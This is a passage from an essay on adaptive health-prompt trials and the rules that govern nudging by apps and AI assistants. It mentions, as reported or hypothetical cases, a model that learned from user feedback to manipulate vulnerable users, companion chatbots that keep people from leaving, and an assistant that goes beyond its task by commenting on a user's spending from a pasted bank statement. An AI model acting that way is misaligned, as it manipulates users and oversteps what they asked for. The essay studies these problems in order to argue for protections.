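If the system couldn't build a personalized schedule at all, it assigned every decision point a probability of 0.5. If incoming data were missing or garbled, it stored them but did not learn from them. MiWaves had no long schedule. When its algorithm failed to respond, the central program sent messages with probability 0.5. When an update failed, the algorithm kept using the previous version of its model.

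A coin flip is a good fallback for the researchers because they know the exact probability and can still use the data. The benefit to participants is less clear. Oralytics participants received prompts at about a third of their decision points on average, so a probability of one half would usually have meant more prompts than the algorithm was sending. Sending nothing would have interrupted people less, but they would have lost a treatment they had joined the trial to get. Because the messages are so mild, the coin flip is acceptable for a few days.

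The backup schedule probably also affected people when the system was working. Trella and colleagues report that the app downloaded a new schedule only when the participant opened it. Someone who did not open the app for two weeks would therefore have reached the part of the old schedule that sent prompts with a fixed probability of 0.5, regardless of how well they were brushing or how many prompts they had received. The algorithm's penalty for frequent prompts would no longer have reduced the number they got, although a person who has stopped opening an app may well want fewer.

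### What went wrong

Both trials had several failures, which the teams discovered in different ways.

| Trial | What happened | How it came to light | How quickly the team fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm's software went down twice, affecting 23 people in November 2023 and 24 in January 2024 | Automatic checks | It was working again the next day |
| Oralytics | Some participants received blank prompt schedules | Staff noticed on a dashboard that few people had prompts scheduled | The next business day |
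| Oralytics | The system saved data for 7 of 79 participants incorrectly | Not reported | Not reported |
| MiWaves | One participant was given the action meant for another | The algorithm's list of active participants did not match the real one | Within a day |
| MiWaves | The cloud computer ran low on memory twice, and the software crashed | The crashes themselves | The team added memory and an automatic warning, which later went off once |

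Trella and colleagues also list several smaller faults in Oralytics. The algorithm lost contact with its database three times, for reasons the team had not found. For six days in November, it could not get one participant's app data because more people had joined the trial and the system was making more requests than the central program allowed. Adding up the people affected on each day in their list gives 109 participant-days, about 2% of the trial's 5,530, so the fallback methods were useful but ran fairly rarely.

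The blank schedules were harder to catch because the algorithm was working properly. It had produced a schedule for everyone, but the central program did not wait long enough to collect them all and sent empty ones to some participants. A check on how many prompts the algorithm had assigned would have found nothing wrong. The 70-day backup apparently didn't help either, since these participants' phones had received a new schedule, though an empty one. The team found the fault because someone noticed numbers on the dashboard that seemed odd.

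Trella and colleagues classify this incident as green, although participants missed prompts they should have received. The classification makes sense for developers who want to know whether their algorithm is at fault, but less sense as a measure of what happened to participants, who presumably don't care which program failed. A trial that reports its red problems to an ethics board should count every failure that affects participants, including those outside the algorithm.

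The lost data are the most serious of the Oralytics failures. Trella and colleagues attributed the loss to "an engineering issue" and left the seven participants out of their analysis. These seven people bore the burden of a 70-day trial, but the researchers could not use their data. The trial also pooled everyone's data, so it would be useful to know whether the faulty records were used in the weekly updates and influenced other people's prompts.

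The MiWaves mix-up happened because the central program sent the algorithm no signal when staff removed the fraudulent participants. The developers added one to keep the two systems' lists of active participants the same. Trella and colleagues rate the problem yellow, which is reasonable when the wrong action is an extra message about managing a bad mood. The same error could have been dangerous if the app had been adjusting medication.

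The MiWaves team chose not to fix one problem immediately because it affected fewer than 3% of decision points. When a participant traveled to another time zone and missed a check-in, the central program skipped its scheduled tasks, and the algorithm received no usable data. The team left the affected data out of the algorithm's updates. They repaired a related error within two business days because it gave the algorithm the wrong time of day for the traveler's later decisions as well.

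### Reconstructing a decision afterward

Suppose an Oralytics participant complains about a prompt she received on the evening of her twelfth day. To explain why the prompt was sent, the team needs to know which version of the model was running, what information about her it used, and what probability of sending a prompt it calculated. If the probability was 0.63, the team also needs the seed, a number that determines the computer's random draw, to repeat the draw and confirm that the result should have led to a prompt.

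The Oralytics system saved all of this, along with every code change. It also saved the raw toothbrush readings, because the main scientific analysis concerns brushing quality, whereas the algorithm's reward includes a penalty for prompting. Researchers might not have been able to recover the brushing score from the reward alone.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing such records by feeding the saved data back into the algorithm and checking that it makes the same decisions. This is easier when the algorithm runs in the cloud, as it mostly did in these trials. A phone or watch may lack the space for a full record, and without one, nobody can reconstruct every decision exactly.

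Researchers outside this group have also asked for better documentation. Figueroa, Aguilera and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive learning algorithms to optimize mobile applications*, describe nine challenges in designing such systems, including how to handle missing or incorrect data while people use the app. They conclude that researchers should document and evaluate their decisions before and during the intervention. A record written at the time is more reliable than an explanation developers write after seeing the results.

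How much outsiders can verify depends on what the team shares. The Oralytics team promised in its registry entry to make anonymized data available on request 12 months after publishing the main results. The MiWaves team stated in its 2023 registration that it did not plan to share individual data, though d3c, a site at the University of Michigan, hosts its analysis code and documentation. Readers can use the code to check the method, but they can't check the results without the data. Twice-daily reports of cannabis use are sensitive even without names, so giving an independent auditor controlled access might be better than publishing them.

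After a trial, the team can examine what the algorithm learned, as the Oralytics researchers did by rerunning their trial in simulation. This helps them design the next version, but it can't help participants whom the first version served badly.

### Data and safety monitoring boards

Many trials have a second committee, called a data and safety monitoring board, to watch for problems that appear while the trial is running. Its members are experts from outside the research team, usually including doctors and a statistician. They review the results as they accumulate and can recommend changing or stopping the trial. Unlike an IRB, which mainly judges the plan, a monitoring board can see whether one group is doing worse than another. In CAST, the monitoring board recommended stopping the two heart drugs.

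The *Data and Safety Monitoring Committee Report* (2025) is a reporting template from the National Institute of Dental and Craniofacial Research (NIDCR), which helped fund Oralytics. It includes a section on quality management and another in which researchers explain how they have responded to the committee's latest recommendations. The second section is valuable because it makes them harder for a team to ignore.

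Oralytics apparently did not have such a board. A copy of its November 2022 registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists "No" under "Data Monitoring Committee". It is unclear whether MiWaves had one, because the copy of its registry entry in trials.co's *Pilot Project 1. Feasibility Pilot of a JITAI to Reduce Cannabis Use* (2023) has no answer to that question.

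A small, low-risk trial can reasonably do without a monitoring board. NIH expects every trial it funds to have a monitoring plan, but generally requires a board only for larger or riskier ones. Boards also tend to meet every few months, which is about as long as MiWaves lasted, so a board would not have caught a blank schedule any sooner than the staff did.

The drawback is a loss of independence. In both trials, the people who had built the algorithm received the alerts and decided how serious each problem was. Nothing suggests that they abused this position, and they published their mistakes in unusual detail. But developers may find it hard to see a flaw in their own design, especially if admitting it would mean stopping a trial they have spent years preparing. One outside expert with access to the dashboard and the authority to pause the prompts would provide some independence at little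 cost.

### An algorithm that works as designed

Almost all of the checks in these trials test whether the software does what its designers intended, so they can't show whether the designers intended the right thing. Suppose MiWaves messages raised both engagement and cannabis use. Because the algorithm is rewarded only for engagement, it would send more of them. The probabilities of sending a message would stay between 0.2 and 0.8, the database would save everything correctly, and the team would receive no alert.

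A milder problem occurred in Oralytics, whose prompts often arrived after people had already brushed. The system was following its specification, and researchers dealt with the problem only in later work. *SigmaScheduling* (2025), for example, uses data from 68 Oralytics participants to test a method that schedules decision points earlier for people whose brushing times are hard to predict. An automatic check could have compared each prompt's time with the brushing time during the trial, but the team's list of problems did not include late prompts.

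A trial could catch more of these failures by monitoring outcomes as well as software. The MiWaves team, for example, could have decided in advance to pause if people reported clearly more cannabis use after messages than after no message. The rule would have to allow for chance, since a team that checks noisy data every day will eventually see an alarming difference even if the messages do no harm.

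An outcome check can find only the harms the team chose to measure. Neither trial's list of problems would identify someone like Rosa, who follows every reminder but resents it. Staff could phone a few randomly chosen participants each week and ask whether they still want the prompts.

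## Rules that already apply to commercial apps and AI assistants

A university team would need its review board's approval before adding weekly phone calls to a study, but a company can usually start, change or stop prompts to its customers without outside approval.

Suppose that at three every afternoon, Nadia's phone shows the message "You've been sitting for a while. How about a ten-minute walk?" The law treats this interruption very differently depending on whether it comes from a university trial, a fitness app or a general AI assistant, even though it is the same in each case.

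### What the Common Rule counts as research

The Common Rule is the US federal regulation that requires the review boards and consent forms described so far. It defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A micro-randomized trial of walking prompts plainly fits, because its findings about prompts are meant for other people to use.

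Under section 46.101(a) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the rule applies only to research on people that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, such as a trial with a grant from the National Institutes of Health. Many universities also have policies that apply similar standards to their privately funded studies.

For covered research, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that participants will give informed consent. Burden counts as a risk. A board may ask why researchers reward an algorithm for engagement rather than for reduced cannabis use, but the rule does not require them to justify that choice.

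### The exemption for benign behavioral interventions

Some research on people is exempt from most of these requirements. The exemption closest to health prompts, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), covers "benign behavioral interventions". Campbell University's *IRB Guidance* (2019) reproduces a federal advisory committee's explanation that full review would add little protection to such studies, because the risk is low and people have agreed to take part.

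The conditions are fairly strict. Participants must be adults who agree in advance to both the intervention and the information being collected. Researchers may collect that information only through spoken or written answers, data entry, or audio or video recording. A review board must also conduct a limited review of the privacy protections, unless researchers record the answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants or show that disclosing the answers would not reasonably expose participants to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.

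The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must be unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The US Social Security Administration's copy of the rule gives three examples: playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions, and deciding how to divide a small amount of cash with someone else. Researchers who deceive participants about the purpose of a study lose the exemption unless the participants agreed beforehand to be misled.

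A trial that sent Nadia a prompt every day for two months would probably not qualify. Two months is hard to call brief, and step counts from a wristband are not answers, data entry or a recording. MiWaves would also have had difficulty because reports of cannabis use could harm participants if they became public.

Even exempt research requires people to agree in advance, which is more than most companies require before testing a new message on their users.

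### Why a company's product test usually falls outside

The Common Rule normally does not cover a company that tests walking prompts with its own money, because the test has no federal connection. The company can often also argue that the test is not research as the rule defines it, because the aim is to improve one product. Under federal guidance on quality-improvement projects, an intention to publish does not by itself make a project research. The same gap explains how Facebook could run its emotion study without a review board's approval.

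The company does come under the rule if it takes federal money for the study, and it usually has to deal with a review board if it works with a university. If it tests a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own consent and review requirements, whoever pays for the study. Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, although a company could still argue that its product test is not research. Gelinas and colleagues note that some mobile health studies, such as those by independent researchers, may fall outside federal regulation.

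A company can send every user a daily prompt without evidence that it helps, but critics may accuse it of experimenting on people if it tests the prompt by randomly withholding it from half of them. Requiring review only for the test would discourage companies from finding out whether their prompts work. But this is a better reason to scrutinize untested prompts than to exempt tests from review. Users in a test also bear a burden for other people's benefit, as trial participants do, but nobody has asked these users whether they are willing.

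### The FDA's line between a medical device and a wellness product

A fitness company could still face government review if its app were a medical device. But since 2016, US law has not counted software as a device if its purpose is to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued in January, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion and extends a lenient policy to some products that may legally be devices. A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to safety. The maker may mention a chronic disease only to claim that a healthy lifestyle may help reduce the risk of the disease or help someone live well with it, and the link between lifestyle and the disease must be generally accepted. The guidance does not bind the FDA or companies.

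The status of Nadia's prompt therefore depends largely on what the company says it does. The first and third claims below are invented, and the second closely follows one of the FDA's examples.

| What the company claims | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The app helps you become more active | The software is not a medical device |
| The app encourages exercise, which may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure when combined with other healthy habits | A wellness product, which the FDA does not intend to review even if it is legally a device |
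| The app treats high blood pressure | Outside the wellness policy, and probably a device |

The FDA's questions about risk cover physical safety, specifically whether a product is invasive, is implanted, or uses a technology such as a laser that could hurt someone without specific controls. They do not cover how often an app interrupts people or which behavior its algorithm rewards. One of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device tracks what people eat and alerts the user, a health care provider or a family member to unhealthy eating. Some users would find an alert to a relative far more intrusive than a suggestion to walk. The agency also says that falling under this policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

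General assistants fit this scheme poorly because their makers offer them for almost everything. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, cite OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people asking ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. They warn that a developer may avoid review by marketing a system as nonclinical even though it assesses symptoms or gives advice about medication. They would base oversight on what a system can do. That would help with dangerous medical advice but do little about a prompt to go for a walk, which is medically harmless and may still be unwelcome.

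### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is the most direct legal limit on influence by AI systems. It prohibits companies from selling or using an AI system in the EU if four conditions are all met:

- The system uses subliminal techniques that work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behavior of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
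- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce it, but many member states missed the deadline for appointing them.

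The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to decide. Under the guidelines, a system that learns to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback can fall under the ban even if its developer did not intend the behavior. This is important because, in experiments, a model trained on user feedback learned to manipulate the most vulnerable users.

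The requirement of significant harm rules out most everyday cases. A companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with "one more thing" may well be using a manipulative technique, but losing a minute or two is not a significant harm. The law allows for harm that accumulates over time, but an authority would have to show that many such moments together led to something serious, such as lost sleep or growing dependence. This would be hard to prove for a particular user.

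The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people toward a healthier lifestyle and away from habits such as smoking. The Commission does not consider it likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. This reading of the ban is close to the view that influence is acceptable if it serves the person's interests. The assistant that secretly gives duller answers after midnight would probably be legal under Article 5(1)(a) as long as its users slept better.

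The ban therefore sets an outer limit on techniques and their effects. It does not require consent, cap the number of prompts or make developers disclose what an algorithm learns from.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

Two American states regulate chatbots that act as companions. California's law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts systems used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The law could well cover a general assistant that people also confide in.

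New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that mainly answers questions is less likely to meet this definition.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day |
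| Reminder during long conversations | Every three hours for users the company knows are minors | Every three hours for all users |
| What the reminder must convey | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human | The chatbot is not human |
| Suicide and self-harm | The company must have a protocol and publish it | The company must have a protocol |
| Enforcement | People who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

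When New York's law took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to companion chatbot companies to remind them of their obligations. Starting in July 2027, California will also require companies to report their crisis referrals and protocols to its Office of Suicide Prevention every year.

Neither law does much about how chatbots keep people talking. An early version of SB 243 would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but lawmakers removed that provision before passing the bill. A companion chatbot can therefore urge an adult to stay indefinitely, provided it does not claim to be human and the company has a plan for users who mention suicide. A 14-year-old gets a reminder to take a break after three hours, but the chatbot may have talked them out of leaving several times by then.

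### Deceptive and unfair practices

Consumer protection law covers far more products because it applies regardless of the technology they use. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws.

The FTC considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do about the product. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

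The FTC can still act against a product that the FDA chooses not to review. For example, the FDA lists improved mental acuity among acceptable wellness claims. But in 2016, Lumos Labs, which makes the Lumosity brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that it lacked good evidence for claiming the games helped people at work and school and delayed mental decline in old age. A fitness company would run a similar risk if it advertised an algorithm that "learns what motivates you" and the algorithm's results looked no different from chance.

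The FTC has also acted against designs that steer people. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled customers in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The same month, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued that order as part of a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

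These rules give people some of the information that consent requires, since a company may not lie about what its product does or hide something important. The rules do not generally require the company to ask before it tries to change a user's habits. A company does not deceive users if it openly rewards its algorithm for time spent in the app. Unneeded prompts are annoying, but few of them would count as a substantial injury, and users can turn most of them off.

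### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers' own rules cover some everyday influence that the law does not. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

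Faithfulness to human intent means working out what people are trying to achieve instead of following their words literally. This could easily become an excuse for paternalism, since a model might decide that a user who asks for help with a spreadsheet really wants to be healthier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that addresses this risk. A model may raise considerations that a user might care about on reflection, such as the likelihood of regretting an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Sugden similarly objects to experts who credit people with hidden wishes.

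Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The Spec's most relevant example, described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), is a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. The model breaks the rule if it places the order without comment, because that ignores the earlier request, or if it flatly refuses. It should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. This is a sensible way to treat someone with conflicting wishes, and it leaves the final choice with the user.

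The same article describes rules against answering a request for help with an unwanted lecture and against replacing human relationships. The model should encourage contact with other people, within the limits of the user's goals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference, should separate what a user said from what it inferred, and should answer questions about personalization fully and accurately. These rules cover much of consent to a goal, but they do not mention consent to an experiment.

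An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that this commitment is unchanged. OpenAI applies it to every product built on its models. OpenAI also promises to be open about the important rules behind a model's behavior, but this promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. Other developers can choose to follow it.

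Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases. The lava cake example is fairly easy because the user had stated the goal. A harder example would be a user who has never mentioned sweets but has asked about diabetes three times this month.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses someone's rational agency. Claude may appeal to a person's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Under Anthropic's test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This test resembles the requirement that designers use only methods they could explain to the person.

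Companies that build products on Claude can restrict or adjust its behavior, but they may not turn it against users, such as by making it invent urgency or exploit their emotions. The constitution treats reliance differently for a person who wants working code than for one who has said they want to learn to program. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help them find other support in their life.

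These rules would allow a charity message like those in Oralytics if the donation were real, but not the needy farewells of companion apps. Like the Model Spec, however, the constitution describes how the model should behave. It doesn't limit the number of messages or give users a way to check which results the company rewarded in training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions public commitments about the intent behind training, but an outsider cannot verify intent by reading a model's answers.

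Voluntary rules can acquire some legal force. If a company tells customers that its assistant never manipulates them while knowing that it does, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. This admission is honest and protects the company somewhat against such a charge, but it makes the Spec harder for users to rely on.

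### What the rules cover

| Rule | Consent | Choice of outcome | Burden | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Required for most studies | A board may question it | Counted among the risks | A board, before and during the study |
| FDA wellness policy | No | No | No | No review of the product |
| EU manipulation ban | No | Only if the effect is seriously harmful | No | National authorities, usually after release |
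| Companion chatbot laws | No | No | Reminders in long conversations | Mainly for suicide risk |
| Consumer protection | Bans misleading information | Only if the company misdescribes it or causes serious injury | Only if it causes serious injury | The FTC and states, usually after a complaint |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Respects goals the user has stated | Limits the goals a model may assume | Discourages unwanted lectures | OpenAI itself |
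| Anthropic's constitution | Favors influence people would endorse | Rejects engagement against the user's interest | No specific limit | Anthropic itself |

None of these rules requires a company to state which behavior its algorithm is meant to increase, or limits the total number of prompts a person receives. None outside the Common Rule requires permission to randomize ordinary users, or requires an independent person to monitor a seemingly harmless algorithm while it learns.

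### One walking prompt from three senders

If the prompt comes from a federally funded university trial, Nadia has signed a consent form that explains the goal, the random draw and the length of the study. The benign-intervention exemption probably does not apply, so a review board has approved the plan, and the researchers must get its agreement before doubling the number of prompts. She can complain to the board. The FDA's wellness policy is unlikely to add any requirements if the trial promotes only general fitness. The FTC has little authority over universities, and the companion laws do not cover an app that sends only prewritten messages. In Europe, the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though the researchers would still have to follow European rules on research ethics.

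A fitness app can legally send the message almost everywhere. Nadia probably installed the app to become more active, so the message serves her own goal, but she may never have agreed to a learning algorithm or a random test. The company can avoid FDA review by claiming only that the app encourages exercise. The EU ban does not apply, because an open suggestion to take a walk is neither manipulative nor likely to cause serious harm. Nadia has a good case under consumer law if the company invented its evidence, but a poor one if the prompts just don't work. If the company built the app on an OpenAI or Anthropic model, that developer's ban on manipulation also applies, but the model may still follow the company's instruction to encourage walking.

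The general assistant is the least certain case, and much depends on how the prompt began. If Nadia asked for a daily prompt, both developers' rules support it. If the assistant inferred from a question about back pain that she would like one, it has treated a guess as a standing preference, which the Model Spec forbids. If the company switched the prompt on for everyone, the company has chosen the goal itself, although OpenAI has promised openness and so would have to tell ChatGPT users about an important change like this.

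The remaining laws hardly affect the assistant's prompt. The FDA has no reason to review a suggestion to walk, and the EU ban would not apply because the prompt, like the fitness app, would not meet its harm requirement. If Nadia also talks to the assistant about her loneliness, the companion laws may entitle her to a notice that it is not human, but not to fewer walking prompts. If the company sends the prompt to a random half of its users to see whether they open the assistant more often, no federal research rule would normally require it to tell her about the experiment.

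## Which trial norms could govern general AI assistants

The company may owe Nadia an explanation of its experiment even though no research rule requires one. That depends on why researchers protect trial participants and whether the same reasons apply to people who use an assistant at home.

A case that begins with a request tests this better than Nadia's walking prompt. Suppose Helen drinks two or three glasses of wine most evenings and wants to cut down to two evenings a week. She asks a general AI assistant with memory to help. It checks in at six every evening and suggests something else to do. Helen replies to jokes and ignores health statistics, so the assistant sends more jokes. After six weeks, she is drinking less. Then the assistant starts, unasked, to comment on her takeout orders and a new coat, using a bank statement she once pasted in to get help with her taxes.

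### The argument for equivalent protection

The case for protecting Helen as researchers protect trial participants runs as follows:

1. Researchers owe participants in trials like Oralytics protection because a system repeatedly tries to change their behavior, learns from their responses, and draws on knowledge they lack.
2. Some general AI assistants do the same to their users.
3. None of these reasons depends on health or on a research purpose.
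4. Companies therefore owe the users of such assistants equivalent protection.

Equivalent protection can take a different form. Helen doesn't need a long consent form if a question in the chat does the same job.

The argument works only if these features of the influence are enough on their own to require protection. No committee reviews personal trainers, although they also try repeatedly to change a client's behavior, learn what works and know more than the client. But the client hired the trainer for one purpose, can watch what the trainer does, and can easily compare experiences with other clients. People need more outside review when they are less able to check these things themselves, and Helen can't see what the assistant has inferred about her or whether it treats other people the same way.

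### Using people to gain knowledge

A critic could object that research rules exist because researchers use people to gain knowledge that mostly benefits others. MiWaves, for example, sent some messages only to collect data. If the company is only trying to help Helen and is not running an experiment, it isn't using her in this way.

This explains only some of the protections. Doctors need a patient's consent before surgery even if nobody will learn anything from the operation. The Belmont Report separates medical practice, which aims only at the good of the patient, from research, which also aims at knowledge. Research gets more outside review partly because the researcher's interest in knowledge may conflict with the participant's interests. A company that earns money when Helen renews her subscription also has an interest that may conflict with hers.

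The label "research" is also applied too loosely to be a basis for deciding what people are owed. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, which compares tests in technology and medicine, points out that hospitals may treat tests of small changes to usual care as quality improvement, and that randomizing alone may not make an evaluation research. Patients in such a test have the same experience whether the hospital calls it research or quality improvement.

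The critic is right about one group of norms. Limits on sending prompts just to collect data, and consent to randomization, matter only if the company experiments. But Helen would still object to the spending remarks if the company ran no experiment and deleted every record of how she responded.

### Influence that nobody designed

Much of an assistant's influence is unintended. Someone who drafts emails with an assistant may start to write more formally, even though the company that built it didn't intend that. Oralytics had a named target behavior and a written list of messages, so its designers could tell people what they were being asked to accept, but a company can't ask permission for effects it hasn't noticed.

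Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so the aim should be to govern that influence rather than prevent it. They distinguish what a model does from the structure of the interaction, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions set that structure. Even if no one planned the remarks about Helen's coat, someone decided that the assistant would remember a bank statement after the taxes were done and could raise new subjects uninvited.

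The assistant also doesn't need a trial's learning algorithm to adapt to her. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes several ways to fit a model to one person. Some change part of the model for each user, while others add the user's past interactions and stated preferences to the model's prompt. A note that Helen responds to jokes is enough to make tomorrow's message more effective. Gârbacea favors systems that learn continuously from ratings, corrections, engagement and the flow of conversation. Learning from engagement would make an assistant much more like MiWaves, but without the 30-day limit. Gârbacea accepts that personalization risks psychological manipulation but thinks developers can manage that risk with safety limits that apply to every user.

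The company's obligations to Helen depend on why the assistant made the remarks about spending. If the company instructed it to promote "financial wellness", the influence is deliberate and the company should have asked her first. If the model generalized from her interest in self-control, the company could not have asked her beforehand, but it should look for such patterns and correct them. If it finds one and decides to keep it, the influence becomes deliberate. A single stray remark hardly requires a procedure.

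The argument therefore covers only part of what assistants do. It applies to the evening check-ins and any campaign about spending, but not to help with a spreadsheet.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt raised a more general doubt about borrowing from medicine in "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI" (2019). By then, dozens of organizations had published AI principles, many of which resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought this agreement was less reassuring than it looked because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

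Doctors broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Their profession has a long history of working out what good practice requires, and its methods for turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees, have been tested. A doctor who abuses a patient's trust may lose the right to practice. AI developers work for companies with many different aims and usually have no comparable duty to the people who use their products.

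This is a serious problem for the claim that the reasons for protection don't depend on health. A trial of toothbrushing prompts needs only a fairly thin account of what is good for people, because almost everyone agrees that healthy gums are better than diseased ones. There is no such agreement about how much Helen should spend on coats. A therapist treating her for drinking who began to criticize her shopping would also answer to supervisors and a licensing board.

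Users may not realize that these duties are missing. Liu and Liu warn that people may take a chatbot's empathy to mean that the chatbot is professionally accountable or that the conversation is legally confidential. In the United States, the main health privacy law generally covers health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so many conversations with consumer chatbots fall outside it. If a chatbot's advice causes harm, it can also be hard to tell whether the developer, the company offering the product or a health care institution is responsible.

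Mittelstadt's comparison shows that copying medicine's principles into a policy document won't achieve much, but it doesn't weaken Helen's claim to protection. If anything, she needs more protection from an adviser with no duty to put her first than from one with that duty. Mittelstadt still saw a use for AI ethics, and suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems and paying more attention to the ethics of organizations than to that of individual engineers. The user's stated goal has to take the place of the missing shared aim, which makes consent more important for an assistant than for a toothbrushing app.

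### The five norms applied to an assistant

| Norm | What it would require | Who could check | Main cost | What breaks in transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Agreement to each behavioral goal, and separately to experiments | The user, or an auditor comparing agreed goals with actual messages | More questions, and fewer people in tests | Nobody screens users or can list everything the assistant may say |
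| Choice of outcome | Disclosure of the user behavior that training rewards, and a target set by the user for any program they request | An auditor with access to the training rewards | Lower engagement and less secrecy | One model serves many goals |
| Burden limits | A cap on unprompted messages and unrequested advice | The user, from a running count | Some useful advice never arrives | Most influence comes in answers the user wanted |
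| Proof of benefit | A comparison with no program | Outside researchers with access to the data | Some users get help later | Rare goals have too few users |
| Oversight | Records, alerts, a fallback method and an independent person who can stop the program | A regulator or an outside evaluator | Staff, storage and a risk to privacy | No short list of actions limits the worst case |

Of the trial norms, consent transfers best to general assistants. Helen's request covers wine but not coats. The assistant could reasonably mention what she spends on wine, since seeing the total might help her cut down. It could also say once that it noticed the takeout orders in the bank statement and ask whether she wants help with spending. If she says no or ignores the question, it should drop the subject.

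But agreement can't replace a trial's screening. People who are physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures if they stop suddenly, so researchers running an alcohol trial would normally ask people how much they drink before enrolling them. Helen is probably not at much risk, but the same assistant will get the same request from people who are. It should ask users how much they drink, and send heavy drinkers to a doctor before helping them plan a week without alcohol. Liu and Liu want such safeguards built in, because a general disclaimer doesn't stop dangerous advice.

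For the choice of outcome, the toothbrushing trial offers a useful model in its cap on the brushing score. Helen wants to drink on no more than two evenings a week, so a suitable weekly score would be

score = min(evenings without alcohol, 5)

Seven dry evenings score no higher than five, so the assistant has no reason to push her toward giving up alcohol completely, which she never said she wanted. The company can use this score without training a separate model by putting her target in the text the model reads, where she can see and change it.

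That target would not change the rewards used to train the underlying model for everyone. If those rewards favored answers that bring people back the next day, Helen might keep up the check-ins as a pleasant evening ritual after she no longer needs them. She could not learn this from her settings, so someone with access to the training has to check.

A cap on messages would limit the six o'clock check-ins, but it would not cover a remark about takeout at the end of a recipe Helen had asked for. Companies should count unrequested advice about a user's behavior as well as notifications. Software that separates this advice from ordinary answers will make mistakes, but a rough count would still show whether such remarks had increased from one a month to one a day, and Helen could set her own limit at zero.

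Proof of benefit is cheap for common goals. Suppose that the number of dry evenings a week varies among users with a standard deviation of 2, and that the company wants a good chance of detecting an average gain of half an evening. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about

16 × (2 / 0.5)² = 256 people

Half of these 512 volunteers would start two months after the other half, as in the sleep study proposed earlier. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find them quickly, but it could not find that many for a rare goal, such as giving up buying antique clocks.

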